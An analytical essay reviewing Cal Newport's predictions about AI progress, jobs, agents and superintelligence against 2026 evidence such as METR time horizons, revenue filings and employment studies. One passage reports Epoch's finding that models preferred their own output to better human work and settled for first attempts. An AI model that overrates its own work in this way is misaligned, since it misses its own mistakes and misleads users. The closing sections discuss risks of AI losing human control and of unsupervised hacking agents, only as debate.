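Lovely's figures show the horizon growing slightly faster after GPT-4. It doubled every 6.7 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and every 6.1 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. He read the figures as a slight slowdown because the total increase fell from 33-fold to 27-fold, but the second increase also took less time. The figures also illustrate his point about comparisons. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists the previous leader, xAI's Grok 4, at 1 hour 50 minutes, so GPT-5's horizon was only 25 per cent longer than that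 of a model users already had.

Some people who expected rapid progress were disappointed too. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. He found that they had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. Progress had sped up, but without the very large jumps he had considered possible.

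Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, gave a bolder reply in September 2025 in "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again". He compared talk of a plateau to people's reaction in the early weeks of Covid, when they looked at the small number of cases and ignored how fast it was growing. He extended METR's trend and forecast that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026. On METR's tasks, models reached eight hours in February at a 50 per cent success rate. At an 80 per cent success rate, they had not reached it by May, when Mythos Preview managed about three hours.

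Even forecasters who believed in the trend underestimated it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. She warned against taking that number literally. METR had few tasks that long, and its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

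### What the METR chart measures

By May 2026 the chart had become the main evidence against Newport, and he devoted a podcast episode to it. In *Is AI About to “Eat Everything”?*, Newport (2026) calls it a well-designed test of programming tools. He says a horizon of 12 hours does not mean that a model can do any job that takes a person 12 hours, or even any programming job of that length. METR itself says the times are for a newcomer who lacks a regular employee's knowledge of the work. Newport attributes the steep rise to post-training on code and, above all, to the "coding harness", the program that runs a language model as a programming agent. Engineers have filled these programs with hand-written rules about how software gets made.

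Newport thinks many people picture AI as rising water that covers one mountain after another. He prefers to picture a river with many tributaries, where explorers can sail a long way up one without learning anything about the next. In his view, AI has gone far in programming, but this doesn't show how far it will get in other fields.

Part of this is right. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures, all of which lean towards programming and mathematics. These fields are ideal for reinforcement learning because computers can check answers automatically. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer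 and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none useful, and models judged philosophical arguments worse than people did.

The gap between AI performance on tests and in ordinary work may be enormous. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had released about their own use of AI. Extrapolating from another index, not from a METR measurement, he estimated that the best models of September 2026 would have a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success. OpenAI's figure for real work inside the company was 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes. When he compared the same models on both measures,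 the gap was still 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

Newport's emphasis on the harness is less convincing. METR gave models fairly simple tools in its original study, and the horizon was already rising exponentially. Epoch AI found a similar speed-up on mathematics questions, where hand-written rules for producing software help little. Newport also says the latest models had the same kind of pre-training as in 2024, but OpenAI's figures, which were not yet public when he wrote, show its pre-training improving rapidly from February 2026.

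He also contrasts the METR chart with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests and has had what he calls a "slow and steady" rise. Much of that contrast comes from the axes. METR's chart curves sharply upwards when its axis is in hours, but a horizon that doubles at regular intervals makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI used a logarithmic scale when it compared the two measures, and both had sped up. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, as degrees do for temperature. If so, neither "exponential" nor "hitting the wall" is a plain fact about AI, and Newport's "narrow" gains are hard to compare with the leap to GPT-4. We can still ask whether any one measure rose faster or slower than before.

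### The right cause and the wrong consequence

AI progress sped up after companies changed their methods, by the broadest measure available. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, when the best score on Epoch's index began growing almost twice as fast as it had over the previous two years. That was 16 months before Newport's essay. He correctly noticed that OpenAI's pre-training had stopped improving much, but mistook this for a slowdown in the models themselves.

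Newport's car metaphor leaves out much of the difference between two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. They had about the same pre-training error, so by his account they were the same car. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. For comparison, Epoch AI scaled its mathematics index to resemble its general one by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

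Ord has offered the best reason to think that such gains will run out. In 2025 he found that reinforcement learning helps reasoning models do better with an answer of a given length, and also leads them to write much longer answers. Most of the improvement on the tests he examined came from the extra length. A company pays for pre-training once but pays for longer thinking on every question, so this kind of progress can become too expensive to continue. Cheaper models have partly offset this cost. By Lovely's figures, processing a million tokens cost $37.50 with GPT-4 and $3.44 with GPT-5.

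Figures from 2026 show that OpenAI's pre-training improved much faster than before, yet two broad capability indexes stayed on their existing trend. Abilities had also grown quickly while OpenAI's pre-training was flat. Newport's forecast of gradual advances assumed that pre-training and abilities would improve together. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that they diverged because models differ in how well they use long outputs, which the pre-training error does not capture.

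## Can AI agents do people's jobs, and could they become superintelligent?

In April 2023 Newport thought ChatGPT was unlikely to disrupt the job market much, because office work depends on knowledge the program lacked. He and some colleagues at Georgetown had recently e-mailed the dean's office about a confusing point in the university's hiring process. The e-mail needed careful wording and had to go to the right person, and Newport wrote that nothing in ChatGPT's broad training could have helped. The program also had little ability to tell whether its own statements were true. Stack Overflow, a message board for programmers, had banned its answers because so many were wrong, and Newport presumed that most employers would hesitate to give work to an "unrepentant fabulist".

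In *My Thoughts on ChatGPT*, a blog post from the same day, Newport told readers that ChatGPT was "almost certainly not going to take your job". The first commenter knew of a company that had just dismissed its four-person marketing department. Its chief executive now got usable copy from ChatGPT in less than an hour, and knew the business well enough to throw out the mistakes. Another reader asked why a company couldn't train the program on its employees' messages to each other. Newport's argument has the same gap in both cases, because local knowledge doesn't have to come from the original training data. The person giving the instructions can supply it, or the company can let the model read its files. A third reader supported Newport with a point that still holds for better models, that ChatGPT can't take responsibility for anything and nobody can fire it for getting something wrong.

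By August 2025 Newport had made his forecast conditional on the sceptics being right. In that case, he wrote, many people would use AI in limited ways, such as looking things up or getting through annoying tasks, and the job market might escape massive disruption. By contrast, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had predicted that AI might wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

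### How big is the market?

Newport asked the sceptics to estimate the economic effect. Ed Zitron, a technology analyst who hosts the podcast Better Offline, called generative AI a $50 billion market, "not a trillion-dollar market". Marcus also estimated $50 billion, "maybe a hundred". Zitron had calculated that seven large American technology companies had spent $560 billion on equipment and buildings for AI in 18 months and earned only about $35 billion from AI.

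Sales have since grown very quickly. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion in the same period of 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). It took in another $17 billion between July and September, according to its filing for a stock-market listing (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). OpenAI's revenue for those three months was $10 billion (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*). At that quarter's pace, the two companies would take in about $108 billion a year, more than Marcus's upper figure even without counting other sellers.

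Most of the larger revenue figures in circulation are run rates, which project a short recent period over a whole year. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees from the past 28 days by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees. This gave $81 billion at the end of October, while its actual third-quarter revenue comes to $68 billion a year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI at $30 billion in January and $105 billion in August. The two companies also count cloud sales differently. When a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100, while OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, found that this difference explained why some investors had heard $70 billion for OpenAI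 when the company's own figure was $50 billion.

Neither Zitron nor Marcus gave a date, so they could say they meant the long run, but within about a year $50 billion had become much too low as an estimate of yearly sales. Zitron's other figure still holds, since the two leading companies together earn roughly a tenth of a trillion dollars a year. Growth may also be slowing. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and Anthropic has warned investors that its own growth will slow, possibly sharply.

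Revenue doesn't settle Zitron's complaint about spending either. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest reported quarter. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second.

### Why the agents of 2025 disappointed

To replace employees, AI would have to carry out tasks. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, said that ChatGPT would start "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling in online forms and booking restaurants. In his December essay for The New Yorker, Newport explains why AI agents worked for programming but for little else.

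A programmer's terminal suits an agent's loop of prompts and actions well. A small set of typed commands can find files, change them and run the finished program, and the computer answers in text. Most other office software expects a person with a mouse. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser, in July 2025, and one reviewer found that a simple click could take it several seconds or even minutes. On a real-estate site it got stuck on a drop-down menu of prices for fourteen minutes, according to Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*

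Engineers were trying two ways to get agents to use websites and other software. Several startups had built copies of popular websites, including Gmail and United Airlines, on which AI could learn how people use a cursor. Others wanted agents to work without a cursor. The Model Context Protocol gives agents a standard way to operate software through text requests, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol would let a traveller's agent deal directly with a hotel's. Newport expected all this to take time, because website owners had spent years trying to keep bots out. These obstacles are reasons to expect a delay, but they are little evidence of what agents can eventually do.

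His more serious objection concerns the language model inside the agent. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Agent, it showed a map the agent had made for a tour of all thirty Major League Baseball stadiums, with one stop in the Gulf of Mexico. Marcus told Newport that planning even a simple trip requires reasoning about time and place, which language models struggle to do.

Newport then asked ChatGPT to write out the plan it would follow if it were booking a hotel. It listed 18 steps and sub-steps, from choosing a website to sending a summary of the reservation, and he was impressed by how thorough it was. But sub-step 4.4 ranked the rooms with this formula:

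α × (location score) + β × (rating score) − γ × (price penalty) + δ × (loyalty bonus)

ChatGPT hadn't said how it would choose the four weights. Newport points out that if γ is too large, the traveller could end up in one of the seediest hotels in the city. This example is weaker evidence than the baseball map, because no agent tried to book anything. A real agent could ask the traveller about their budget, or compare a few rooms without a formula, as most people do.

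### The arithmetic of eighteen steps

Newport also passes on a warning that agents amplify errors. One popular benchmark gave versions of GPT-5 a hallucination rate of around 10 per cent, meaning that they made things up about that often, and a single misstep can ruin a long task. He doesn't do the calculation, which is the same as for a long list of moves in the Towers of Hanoi. If every one of *n* steps must succeed, and each succeeds with probability *p* whatever happened before, then:

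probability of finishing = *p*^*n*

An agent that is 90 per cent reliable at each step finishes an 18-step task 15 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent reliability, it finishes 83 per cent of the time. Small improvements in a model can therefore turn a useless agent into a fairly good one, so the formula doesn't support the idea that agents will improve only gradually.

But the 10 per cent figure doesn't belong in this formula. A hallucination rate measures how often a model invents facts, and setting a date filter on a website doesn't require recalling any. The failure rate could be far below 10 per cent for that step and far above it for judging whether a neighbourhood is pleasant.

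The formula also assumes that an agent never corrects itself. In fact the control program reports the result of each action, so the model may see that something went wrong. Suppose it notices a share *c* of its errors and gets one more try at each of those steps. The chance of getting through a step then rises from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*cp*, with these results for 18 steps:

| Reliability of each step | No errors noticed | Half noticed | 90 per cent noticed |
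|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 15% | 36% | 71% |
| 99 per cent | 83% | 91% | 98% |

Much depends on whether the agent can tell that it has made a mistake. In programming it often can, because a faulty program crashes or fails a test. A room booked for the wrong month looks just like a successful booking, and the hotel may not refund it. The argument that errors compound is therefore much stronger for Newport's hotel example than for the software tasks in METR's time horizons, where agents now succeed half the time at work that takes a skilled person many hours. To succeed half the time at such a task with 500 steps, an agent must get each step right, after any corrections, about 99.86 per cent of the time.

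### Agents at work in 2026

The Remote Labor Index tests whether this carries over to paid work. It gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is judged at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, two months before Newport's essay, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. That very low score supports his verdict on the year. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 per cent.

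That is a very large change in thirteen months, though even the best agent fails on most of the projects. Freelance work also leaves out much of what Newport had in mind in 2023, because a client who hires a stranger has to put the necessary information in the brief. The sender of that e-mail to the dean's office had to know how the institution worked.

Epoch AI ran a test closer to ordinary employment, giving six recent models tasks from its own work, and published the results in November 2026 as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. When graded by hand against this standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks,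 the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference matters for the table above because an agent that overrates its own work will miss many of its mistakes.

Newport had meanwhile looked into how businesses used AI. His June 2026 essay, "Instead of Taking Your Job, A.I. Might Transform It", begins with a summer job he had in high school, writing rough programs for a consulting firm, including one to track timesheets and another to track the IT department's inventory. Small-business owners told him that they now used AI to make similar programs. In his blog summary, Newport says this is nothing like the power loom, which made large numbers of workers superfluous, and he calls the effects of AI so far "both weirder and less dire" than the predictions.

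He also noticed that some of the people making these predictions had changed their minds. Altman said he was "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse, and Amodei now expected AI to replace large parts of jobs and change what employees do. Yet as recently as February, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had predicted that AI would perform most professional tasks at a human level within 12 to 18 months.

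Newport's interviews show how some enthusiastic owners use the tools, but they are poor evidence of whether AI is eliminating jobs. A small firm may have no department to close, and its owner may not know when a bigger company decides not to advertise a vacancy. One of his readers objected that many companies were already making large layoffs because of AI. Another suspected that managers in trouble prefer to blame AI because it sounds better to investors, and a third quoted Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who called blaming layoffs on AI "too lazy".

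Employment records are better evidence, and they are mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but they saw no widespread displacement. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Young people in Canada were also having a harder time in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to some other cause. Newport's claim that AI is not hollowing out the workforce as a whole therefore fits the evidence up to late 2026, though his essay is less reassuring for people looking for their first job.

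In January 2026 Newport wanted to stop discussing forecasts and react only to the "real, present capabilities" of AI. When the educator Sal Khan wrote that AI would displace workers on a scale few people realised, Newport's answer was "says who?" That is a reasonable question to ask someone selling a product. But a student choosing a degree has to guess what the job will be like in four years, and anyone who judged agents by their 2.5 per cent result in October 2025 would have been badly prepared for the following autumn.

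### Can AI build better AI?

Predictions of superintelligence often depend on recursive self-improvement, in which each AI helps build a better one. In the podcast episode "The Case Against Superintelligence", Newport replied to an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that a superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Newport said that a "word-guessing" model trained on human text was exceedingly unlikely to write better code than any human programmer could. He reasoned that the training data can't include a program for building a superior AI, since nobody has written one. He added that making models bigger had stopped producing large gains, and that the systems Yudkowsky calls uncontrollable are only unpredictable, because they have no intentions.

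The blogger dotterrer, a regular listener who usually agrees with Newport, answered each of these points in *In Defense of Superintelligence*. A chess program can steer a game towards a win without having desires, and an AI could steer events towards harm in the same way. Language models can combine the patterns they learn into things nobody has written. Self-improvement can begin with engineers who use AI to work faster and so produce better AI. A slowdown in today's methods would delay superintelligence, but wouldn't show that it is impossible.

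dotterrer has clearly won the argument about new ideas, because the mathematical proofs that language models found in 2026 were not in their training data. The point about people in the loop is also right, but it proves less than it may seem to, because a feedback loop doesn't have to make progress explosive. Suppose one advance in AI speeds up research enough to bring a second advance half as large, and each later advance brings another half its own size. All of them together add up to only twice the first. Progress becomes explosive only if each advance brings another at least as big, and researchers have to measure whether it does.

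Anthropic's figures suggest a strong feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI. According to its October 2026 securities filing, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic also estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

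The same October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI also wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company credited the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment. Seven weeks later, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

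The two companies' reports conflict less than they seem to, because an engineer can produce far more code without making research go much faster. If Claude did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only a third faster. The remaining human work would limit the speed, and finding good ideas may be the hardest part of that work. In October 2026 Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent.

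Newport was therefore wrong to dismiss self-improvement as copying old code, and right that the fully automatic version did not exist. But the share of research that Claude led rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, so a test result from October may not hold for long.

### "Doom trolling" and dangerous agents

Newport returned to the subject in the New York Times in June 2026, after Anthropic published a report called "When A.I. Builds Itself". The company wrote that AI might be moving closer to designing its own successor, and that this could lead to people "losing control". It favoured slowing down if that were possible, but thought it had to keep up as long as less cautious developers pressed ahead. Newport called this sort of warning "doom trolling". In the extracts quoted in West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel*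 (2026), he describes two possibilities and calls both monstrous. If the companies believe the danger is real, they must stop at once and press everyone else to stop; otherwise, they are frightening millions of people to attract investors, engineers or helpful regulation.

Newport compares Anthropic to a carmaker that announces its trucks may start bursting into flames but keeps selling them because it considers automotive progress inevitable. In *Dear AI Companies*, a podcast episode about the article, he urges listeners to stop playing along.

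The comparison is partly right, because companies do choose what they build. But it misses a difference on which Anthropic's defence depends. Ford can end the danger from a truck that catches fire by no longer making it, whereas a rival's superintelligence would be just as dangerous if Anthropic closed. Someone can therefore believe in the danger and still think that leaving the race would make it worse. That belief may be mistaken or self-serving, but Newport's two options don't include it. We also can't tell from the companies' motives whether AI is learning to improve itself.

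Three months later an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans. He put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade and said that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Newport replied to them in a September post. He doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because the models' abilities are too uneven and limited. He compared building ever more powerful hacking agents that run unsupervised to letting horses loose in Times Square with Gatling guns on their backs.

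Epoch's tests of office work and research support Newport's claim that AI's abilities are uneven. They don't show that AI progress has a limit, and an AI could be poor at many tasks and still be good enough at AI research to speed it up. Newport's case against unsupervised hacking agents is stronger because it doesn't depend on whether such a limit exists.

Newport's claim that companies could give up these agents with "essentially zero impact" on their expected revenue is harder to accept. Ordinary programming agents, which he considers safe, also become more valuable as they work longer without help, and finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or to break in. The Straits Times attributes part of OpenAI's recovery in 2026 to a greater focus on agents that automate customers' work. A company could still withhold the hacking tools and have a person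 monitor the agents. Newport has since turned to what governments might require. In the Hoover Institution's *Boomers, Burners, And Flying Cars With Cal Newport* (2026), he discusses the questions he wants Congress to ask the heads of AI companies.
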